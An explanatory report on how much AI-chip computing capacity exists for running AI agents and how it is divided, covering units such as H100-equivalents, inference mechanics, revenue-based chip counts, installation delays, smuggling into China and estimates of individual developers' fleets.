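# How much computing capacity is available to AI agents, and how it is divided

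## What computing capacity for AI agents consists of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, and acting on what the tools return. Computing capacity for agents is the hardware that can run such programs at a given time. It includes the specialised chips that run the model, the ordinary processors that run the tools, and the memory, networks, buildings and electricity that both need.

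The chips that run agents also train new models, answer chat questions and rank advertisements, so the number of agents that could run depends on both how many chips exist and how companies divide them. Companies rarely publish that division, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. It provides arithmetic and fast memory. Its arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles the speed, so a FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without that number of bits, called the precision. The chip is packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model's weights, the numbers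 learned during training. At full load one chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so they run on several chips linked together in a server or rack. For example, DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, while Nvidia's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A server combines several AI chips with ordinary processors (CPUs). A rack is a cabinet of servers with links fast enough for many chips to run one model together.

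The data centre supplies what a deployed system needs beyond its chips, which Epoch AI says includes networking switches, host CPUs, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land. A chip does no work if any of these is missing, so the useful quantity is the operating stock, meaning the chips that are installed, powered and usable, rather than all the chips ever sold.

### The units, and what each one hides

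A count of chips gives an old, slow chip the same weight as a new one. By late 2025, Nvidia chips made up about half of those shipped by the five largest designers but over 66% of the computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's estimate. The two measures can diverge within months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

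The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this. It is a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed divided by that of one H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022. It leaves out memory, which agents depend on heavily. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of AI development, counts the world's chips in H100e but uses memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory, to calculate how many research agents could run.

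Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, proposed a measure for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On this index, total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index assumes that each request comes with about 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On that workload, one GB300 has eight times the modelled capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, though its lead in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. These figures are calculated, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half its calculated throughput. The H200 might fall short by a similar proportion, so that result alone does not overturn the eightfold ratio,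 but it is a reason not to treat the index as a count of agents.

Gigawatts are a useful measure of capacity because data-centre operators know them and sometimes disclose them. One gigawatt runs fewer than a million 1,000-watt chips, because the cooling, the network and the CPUs also draw power. A figure in gigawatts doesn't account for the age of the chips either, and Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, released in 2020. Which chip ranks higher can also depend on the unit. In OpenAI's own measurements, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, its inference chip had 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's rack systems, but Nvidia's GB300 led by 20 to 25% per package.

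A figure in dollars is ambiguous because it may be the cost of making the chips, the price a buyer pays for them, the cost of a finished data centre, or a year's rent. Epoch AI's figure of roughly $53 billion for 2025 covers only the components of chips from four designers. Prices also change separately from capacity. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and did 17 times as much computation per dollar. But the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a fixed budget rented fewer hours on the same chip.

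Tokens per second is the measure closest to what a user receives. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, somewhat shorter than an English word on average. Each figure holds only for a particular model, text length and number of simultaneous requests. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip produces the most tokens in total when it serves many users at once. Each user then tends to wait longer. For agents, text length matters at least as much as the number of simultaneous requests. OpenAI tested its chip at about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, a small fraction of the context in Li's agent workload.

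### Training, research compute and inference

Training is computing that sets or changes a model's weights. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, which an agent does whenever it calls its model. Research compute covers experiments, data generation and unreleased models, but not the final training run of a released model. According to the title of a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute.

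The purpose of the work determines whether computing time counts as research or inference. A trained model that writes practice problems for its successor runs exactly as it would for a customer, but the time counts as research. The split is hard to establish partly because an outside observer measuring power use could not tell the two apart.

### How a model reads and writes

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads its input in parallel. The chip fetches the weights from memory and applies them to thousands of tokens at a time, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each one, so memory speed is the limit. Operators reduce this repeated fetching by decoding for many users together, so that one fetch serves them all.

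The KV cache stores intermediate results so that a model can continue from earlier text without processing it again. It grows with the text. Users served at the same time share the model's weights, but their caches are mostly separate, so memory can fill up while much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue that the standard ways of judging hardware cover arithmetic speed and memory speed but omit memory capacity. In their calculations for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, most agent workloads could need more memory per request than a single B200 has. That model has an older design, and some newer ones store far less per token, but Zhao and Liu still regard the KV cache as the main difficulty with long contexts.

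"Utilisation" can therefore mean either the share of available chip time spent on useful work or the share of peak arithmetic speed achieved, and the two are easy to confuse. A chip that decodes all day may have close to 100% utilisation measured by time but very low utilisation measured by arithmetic speed.

### One agent task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that returns wrong dates. The token counts below are invented, but the order of events is typical.

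The agent's software runs on a CPU. It sends the model the request, its standing instructions and a description of each available tool, 10,000 tokens in all. The model reads them and writes a short command to open two files. A CPU fetches the files, which add 20,000 tokens, and the software calls the model again with the files added to the earlier text. This time the model writes a correction. A CPU saves it and runs the project's tests in an isolated environment. The test results add 2,000 tokens, and in a third call the model checks them and reports that the job is done.

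| Model call | New input (tokens) | Input repeated from earlier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which files to open | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Write the correction | 20,000 | 10,100 | 500 |
| Check the test results | 2,000 | 30,600 | 200 |

The model has written 800 tokens and received 72,700, more than half of which it had already processed. If the KV cache from the previous call still exists, the chip needs to prefill only the new input, but if the operator has deleted it to make room for another user, the chip must process the whole conversation again. Keeping the cache takes up memory during the test run, when the model is doing no work for this user.

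Real tasks are longer, and repetition increases with length. Zhao and Liu cite an average of 20 to 30 exchanges per task, and contexts that quickly reach 300,000 tokens in coding and sometimes pass a million. If a conversation starts at 30,000 tokens and gains 2,000 with each of 24 further calls, the model receives 1.35 million tokens of input over the 25 calls, 94% of which repeats input from earlier calls.

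Usage records show much the same. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. The figure covers only that platform and comes from a chart by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The same article cites a call-centre consultancy whose own agents were rereading old conversation for 96% of their input in September. Raw token counts therefore greatly overstate the arithmetic that agents require. They are a better guide to the demand for memory, since the operator has to store the old text between calls.

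The steps between model calls need their own hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* describes a test agent whose tools read, write, edit and search files and run build and test commands. These tools are ordinary Python functions that don't need an AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack* reports Arm's argument that running more agents at once has little benefit if the AI chips then sit idle waiting for the CPU. Arm has an interest in this claim because it sells a CPU for this market, but the test agent clearly does depend on work done outside the AI chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, notes in its glossary entry *Agentic inference* that tool delays also cause bursts of traffic and that an agent may start several subagents, each with its own growing context.

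### From chips sold to agent sessions

An estimate of the computing capacity for AI agents starts with the number of chips sold, subtracts those not yet operating, and keeps only those that a particular developer can use, whether owned or rented. It then takes the share of that capacity used for inference, narrows this to the share used for agents, and converts the result into agent sessions. A session is one running instance of an agent, which alternates between model calls, tool use and waiting.

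| Step | Main evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Financial reports and company disclosures | Inferred from reported figures |
| Chips operating | Sales, less an allowance for installation time | Inferred |
| Chips a developer can use | Disclosed power, cloud spending, known sites | Disclosed in part for a few developers, otherwise inferred |
| Share given to inference | Reported spending and revenue | Mostly inferred |
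| Share given to agents | Token counts from single platforms | Inferred |
| Sessions served | Benchmarks of particular models on particular chips | Measured in tests, inferred for a whole fleet |

The starting point is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a different method for each chip designer, depending on the available data. The total sold also includes chips not yet installed. Of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million are in operation. Errors multiply from step to step, so if three steps could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the highest answer would be 64 times the lowest. The last step also requires knowing the mix of chips, not just their total in H100e, because newer chips run more agents per H100e.

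Some published figures skip steps. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, multiply the number of chips that projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory would allow by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is what the hardware could support if it ran nothing else. They also define an agent as a session that never stops, so each one supplies 168 hours a week, as many as more than four full-time jobs. Converting those hours into worker-equivalents requires a further judgement about speed and quality. One worker-equivalent is the amount of agent output judged equal to one person's working time on tasks the agent can do. Spare capacity is narrower than any of these totals, because it includes only operating chips that could serve more inference now without displacing work their users value more.

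OpenAI at the end of 2025 is the best-documented case to follow through the chain, because the company disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. Both figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add around 25%.

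## Counting the AI chips in operation

Chip designers report their revenue every quarter but rarely their unit sales, so most counts of AI chips are estimates based on revenue. The most detailed public count, by Epoch AI, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The designers it leaves out, among them Meta, Microsoft and Intel, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

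### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation has four steps.

1. Take the quarter's revenue from AI chips. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into networking and "compute", and compute has made up 80 to 85% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI treats 95 to 99% of compute revenue as hardware sales and the rest as software and cloud services.
2. Split that revenue between chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, they put sales of the new Blackwell generation at $11 billion, about a third of data-centre revenue.
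3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which gives a number of chips.
4. Multiply each number of chips by that model's speed in H100e, and add up the models.

The same steps for the other designers, with different evidence, lead to a world total.

Price is the weakest input, and a price that is 10% too high makes the count of chips about 10% too low. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200), or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI attributes $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which implies a price nearer $30,000. Blackwell chips are harder to price because Nvidia sells most of them in racks of 72, and the price of a rack includes networking and other parts. Estimates range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million per rack, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip.

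The number of TPUs Google buys can be estimated by dividing what it pays Broadcom by the price per chip. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion in 2025. About 65% of it came from custom chips, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of that. A seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make, so at a gross margin of 60% it would sell for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. Epoch AI uses $12,000. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's.

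The estimates for AMD also start from revenue, mainly the company's disclosure that it sold more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' unit counts, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). It largely follows SemiAnalysis, whose account is more detailed. Cambricon publishes its unit sales, which imply about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, each about a quarter as fast as an H100. That adds roughly 29,000 H100e, too few to change a world total much.

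### One quarter worked through

The table applies the last two steps to Nvidia's sales from July to September 2025, using the quarterly data that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell-generation chips. The H20 is a much slower Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules.

| Chip | Sales | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
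| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

The sales column is an estimate made by multiplying the number of chips by the average price, so the division only reverses that calculation and doesn't test it. The total is at least consistent with Nvidia's reported compute revenue of $111 billion from February to October 2025, an average of $37 billion a quarter.

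The 90% interval for the B300 is 461,000 to 638,000 chips. Nvidia's total would be 2.0 million H100e if all four chip models were at the bottom of their intervals, and 2.8 million if all were at the top.

Google's TPUs add 0.80 million H100e for the quarter, AMD's chips 0.20 million, Huawei's 0.13 million and Amazon's about 0.22 million, bringing the world total to 3.7 million. Amazon's share is lower than in the January data because Amazon later disclosed a smaller number of chips.

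### Checking the count against disclosures and power

According to Huang's figures, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model may assign too much revenue to Hopper or too high a price to Blackwell. If Huang's figures are exact and the missing Blackwells are B200s or B300s, the model's total is about 0.9 million H100e too low, or 5% of everything sold by then.

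The estimate for Amazon was much further off. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, based on satellite images of two large data centres, statements from Amazon and analysts' views on what share of the chips those sites held. Epoch noted in the data that it was relatively confident the true number exceeded 2 million. In February Amazon disclosed that it was 1.4 million. The correction lowered the world total by only about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4%, because Trainium2 is a fairly slow chip. The same percentage error in the Nvidia estimate would shift the total by about 6 million H100e, though that estimate is supported by reported revenue.

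Electric power provides a coarser check, which would catch a threefold error in the count but not a 20% error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e when the data launched, and the chips' maximum draw at more than 10 gigawatts. Servers, cooling and the rest of the building roughly double that, to more than 20 gigawatts, or about 1,300 watts per H100e. The total power fits the estimate of tens of gigawatts for all AI data centres.

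OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100e work out to about 1,100 watts per H100e, which is plausible for a newer fleet. This is only weak evidence that the two estimates are right, because they share their main inputs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion between them assumes OpenAI received the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold several months earlier.

### The total sold

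The table below breaks down the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. It adds the quarterly data through September, with the figures for Amazon's chips corrected, to fourth-quarter figures from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales in the same unit.

| Designer | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 million | 67% |
| Google | 3.8 million | 18% |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 6% |
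| Amazon | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 3% |
| Total | 20.5 million | 100% |

New chips make up most of the total. Nvidia had sold 10.7 million H100e by the end of September 2025. Blackwell accounted for 5.7 million of that within a year of its first sales, Hopper for 4.6 million, and the A100 generation for 0.3 million.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but each covers only one chip model in one quarter. When models and quarters are added together, their errors partly cancel, unless they have a common cause, such as an assumed price that is too high throughout. In the quarter used as an example, cautiously assuming that the errors for all of Nvidia's models go in the same direction gave a range from about 15% below the estimate to 18% above it. The same percentages applied to 20 million give a range of 17 to 24 million.

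Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, and its published growth rates can be used to extrapolate the total. Chip designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025. If sales grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the next three quarters would add 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million, bringing the total to about 33 million by the end of June 2026 and 42 million by the end of September. Extrapolating from the mid-2025 total of about 12 million gives nearly the same figure for June, since growth by a factor of 2.6 over the following year brings it to 32 million.

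The newest estimate for Google's TPUs is also consistent with the total of 42 million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. That would be 22% of the 9.0 million calculated for the quarter, the same share that Google had at the end of 2025. The total is still an extrapolation, and it would be too high if sales slowed during the summer.

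### From chips sold to chips running

A chip enters the sales data when it is ready for installation, or sometimes earlier. Sales are growing so fast that even a short delay between sale and operation greatly reduces the estimate of chips in use. Designers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 8 million of them in the second half of the year. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, the total sold by the end of September. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were operating, the total sold by the end of June.

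The evidence on the delay comes mainly from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it said installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said a matter of weeks. These short times favour the estimate of 16 million. But Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any data centre receives them, which would make the full delay longer than CoreWeave's installation time. Applying the same two delays to the extrapolated total for the end of September 2026 gives an operating stock of 26 to 33 million.

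Using a fixed delay also means assuming that electricity will be ready on time. At full load, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 would draw about 2 gigawatts, and the data centres housing them about 4, roughly twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of that year. Chips stay in warehouses when a site has no power, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some may never run. A power shortage would therefore lengthen the delay when sales were highest.

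Retired chips have a fairly small effect on the count. Epoch AI does not subtract them, and estimates of how long a chip lasts range from about three to six years. But the chips in the data from 2022 and 2023 amount to only 1.6 million H100e, so if their owners had scrapped them all by the end of 2025, the total would fall by 8%. The data also leaves out failures, so a broken chip and its replacement both count. If 5% of installed chips were out of service at any moment, 16 million H100e would fall to 15.2 million, a smaller change than one more month of delay would cause.

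### How fast sales and the stock grow

Two of Epoch AI's growth rates measure different quantities over different periods, so they can look inconsistent. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October it reported that new capacity had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

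The 3.3 comes from a trend line through quarterly sales, despite the word "total". Both rates measure growth in sales, and they differ because they cover different years. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, which averages about 3.3 times a year (the cube root of 37.5). An average that includes 2023 is a poor guide to the current pace. An older Epoch AI series, for Nvidia's chips alone since 2019, showed growth of 2.3 times a year, much closer to the recent rate of 2.5.

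The stock of AI chips grows at a different rate from sales, as annual sums of the quarterly data show. Over a year, the stock grows by a factor of one plus the ratio of that year's sales to the stock at the start of the year.

| Year | H100e sold in the year | Growth of sales | Total sold by year's end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | | 0.3 million | |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 4.6 times | 1.6 million | 5.6 times |
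| 2024 | 5.2 million | 4.0 times | 6.7 million | 4.3 times |
| 2025 | 13.7 million | 2.7 times | 20.5 million | 3.0 times |

The first two rows include only Nvidia and Google, which slightly inflates the growth for 2024. In 2025 the total tripled although sales grew only 2.7 times, because the total from earlier years was so small. If sales then grew 2.5 times a year, reaching 34 million in the first year, the total would grow 2.7 times that year and 2.6 times the next, and its growth rate would gradually fall to that of sales.

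The figure of 2.5 may not hold. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They could also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

Memory bandwidth, which H100e leaves out, has grown faster than arithmetic speed. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips was 70 million terabytes per second and growing 4.1 times a year. It multiplied the number of each type of chip shipped by that chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports the H100 and H200 together, though the H200 has 76% more memory, so Epoch AI estimated the H200's share of each quarter's sales from press reports and company statements. Under different assumptions about which versions of each chip sold best, the total ranged only from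 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, and growth from 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. These ranges do not account for chips that were shipped but never installed.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up, which sales figures do not show. In October 2026, it estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries had about 18%. These shares are based on where the hardware is, but a company in one country can rent chips in another.

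China's share is the most uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It also estimates that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at that date, excluding smuggled chips, according to a press report quoted in the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings China's total to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. The share ranges from 7% to 14% between the low and high smuggling estimates.

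The smuggling estimate relies largely on indictments and journalism. It is somewhat higher than estimates by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but each estimate's median falls within the uncertainty intervals of the other two. Epoch AI counts only chips physically moved into China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally permit, so they can use more computing power than the chips inside China provide.

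Customs records have the same weakness, because smugglers falsify them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $35,000 per GPU for an H100 server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s, a small part of the median smuggling estimate. Other routes, or goods that neither country recorded, would have to account for the rest.

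Federal Reserve staff (2026) had a similar problem with data on individual computing clusters. They treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because those figures include only verified systems.

### How counts go wrong

The number of chips is easy to confuse with the number of H100e. Epoch AI's overview gives roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, and its estimate in H100e for the end of that year is also about 20 million. The two match because the average chip sold since 2022 was about as fast as an H100. For recent sales, they differ widely. Nvidia's 1.0 million chips in the worked quarter equaled 2.4 million H100e, while the nearly 1.5 million H20s it sold through September 2025 equaled only about 0.2 million. Counting chips therefore greatly overstates what the H20s added to China's capacity.

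Double counting is common because the same chip can appear in its designer's sales, its owner's inventory and its tenant's capacity. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e are part of the 12 to 16 million in operation, and most of them belong to cloud companies that rent them out. Nvidia also rents back some of the chips it has sold to cloud companies. Smuggled chips can also be counted twice. Nvidia's revenue already includes them, so they change the split between countries but not the world total.

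Announced capacity is often mistaken for operating capacity. Amazon had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running at its data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, by October 2025 and planned to have a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's central estimate for late December was 714,000, so counting the planned million would have overstated the number of chips operating there by about 40%.

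## Finding out who has use of the chips

The company that owns an AI chip often doesn't decide what runs on it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the capacity they use. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

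A list of owners is therefore a poor guide to who can run agents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) instead estimates the capacity that five American developers own, rent or receive from a parent company. In these estimates, a chip is in "use" if it is operational and available to the developer, even when it is idle.

### Where an operator can get capacity

Either a model's developer or a customer who pays for access to the model may run an agent. The computing capacity can come from six kinds of source, only some of which have a known size.

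| Source | Examples | What is known of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale clouds | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | About 14 million H100e sold to them and Meta by the end of 2025, including chips they keep for themselves |
| Specialised GPU clouds | CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius | No total; perhaps 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e at CoreWeave in early 2026 |
| A developer's own sites | SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 | About 0.55 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
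| Capacity rented from a competitor | Anthropic at Colossus 1 | About 0.28 million H100e at that site |
| A firm's own servers | Companies, universities, governments | No separate count |
| Personal devices | Laptops, phones | Outside the count of AI chips |

Epoch AI found that Google owns the most computing capacity, about 5 million H100e, largely because it designs its own TPUs. Outside customers can rent only part of that. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025, and some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers.

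The figure for CoreWeave comes from its revenue, which was about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At $1.30 to $2 per H100e-hour, this revenue would pay for 460,000 to 700,000 H100e. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of the revenue. Adding CoreWeave's capacity to Microsoft's would therefore count many chips twice.

A company can have a site to itself without owning it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity for about $125 billion over five years. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. It warned investors in its share prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

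The available data give only an upper limit on the size of the market for firms' own servers. About 29% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, or 6 million H100e, belonged to owners other than the five largest. Chinese companies held about 1.8 million of that, including smuggled chips, and xAI held about 0.6 million. The remaining 3.5 million or so belonged to specialised clouds and all other companies, universities and governments, and Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of it.

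Personal devices add little capacity for running large models. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold fewer than 32 billion weights at one byte each, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1, so a coding agent on a laptop usually calls a model in a data centre.

### OpenAI's fleet, from its power

OpenAI's disclosed power capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A reader can convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips by hand, using data on Nvidia's sales.

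1. Assume that the 1.9 gigawatts is the power of the computing equipment alone, without cooling.
2. Find the power per chip, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI uses about 1,450 watts for a Hopper chip and 2,090 for a Blackwell.
3. Assume that OpenAI received the mix of chips that Nvidia had sold a few months before, about 1.48 Hoppers for each Blackwell. That combination draws 1.48 × 1,450 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts.
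4. Divide 1.9 gigawatts by 4,240 watts. The result is 448,000 Blackwells and 663,000 Hoppers.
5. Convert to H100e. A Hopper counts as 1 and a Blackwell as 2.53, so the fleet comes to 663,000 + 1,133,000 = 1.80 million H100e.

Epoch AI's full model also includes older A100 chips and varies each input. It gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's "1.9 gigawatts" referred to the computing equipment or to whole buildings, which OpenAI did not say. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant the equipment, which is how the industry usually quotes power. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, its fleet would be just over 1 million H100e. The estimate also depends on the delay between sale and installation, because a longer delay means that fewer of the chips running in December 2025 were Blackwells.

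### OpenAI's fleet, from its spending

Another way to estimate how many chips a developer rents is to use its cloud bill. Renting one chip all year costs 8,760 times the hourly price, so the number of chips is the developer's yearly rate of spending divided by that amount.

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and 2.4 times as much, $16.3 billion, in 2025. If spending grew smoothly at that rate, it had reached about $24.5 billion a year by the end of December 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the fleet was then $24.5 billion ÷ (8,760 × $1.70) = 1.64 million H100e. Using the 2025 total instead would give the average fleet during the year, 1.09 million H100e, which is a third lower.

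The price per H100e-hour is an assumption. Epoch AI converts prices from an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour on long contracts, but OpenAI was probably still paying more on some older ones. The calculated fleet would be 2.15 million H100e at $1.30 and 1.40 million at $2. A cloud bill can also include storage and other services, which would make the calculated fleet too large.

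| End of year | Disclosed power | H100e from power | Watts per H100e | H100e from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,560 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1,090 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, but its computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more per watt. The growth in 2024 is less certain than it looks in the table because OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so "0.2" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

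The close match between the power and spending estimates for 2025 is better evidence than the check of watts per H100e against Nvidia's sales, because the power calculation uses neither spending nor price. But the two methods are not fully independent. One reason Epoch AI gave for reading the gigawatts as equipment power was that the result then agreed better with the spending estimate. For 2024 the results differ by about 30%, though each lies close to or within the other's interval. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI reported its capacity as of a particular date, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

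### The other developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates for five developers in September 2026. They describe the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own statement of its power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
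| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about two sites |

Anthropic had not published how much power it had, so the estimate starts from the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to it in a memo to investors. In the memo, which Kim quotes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI argued that it had more capacity than Anthropic, so it had a reason to put Anthropic's figure low. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

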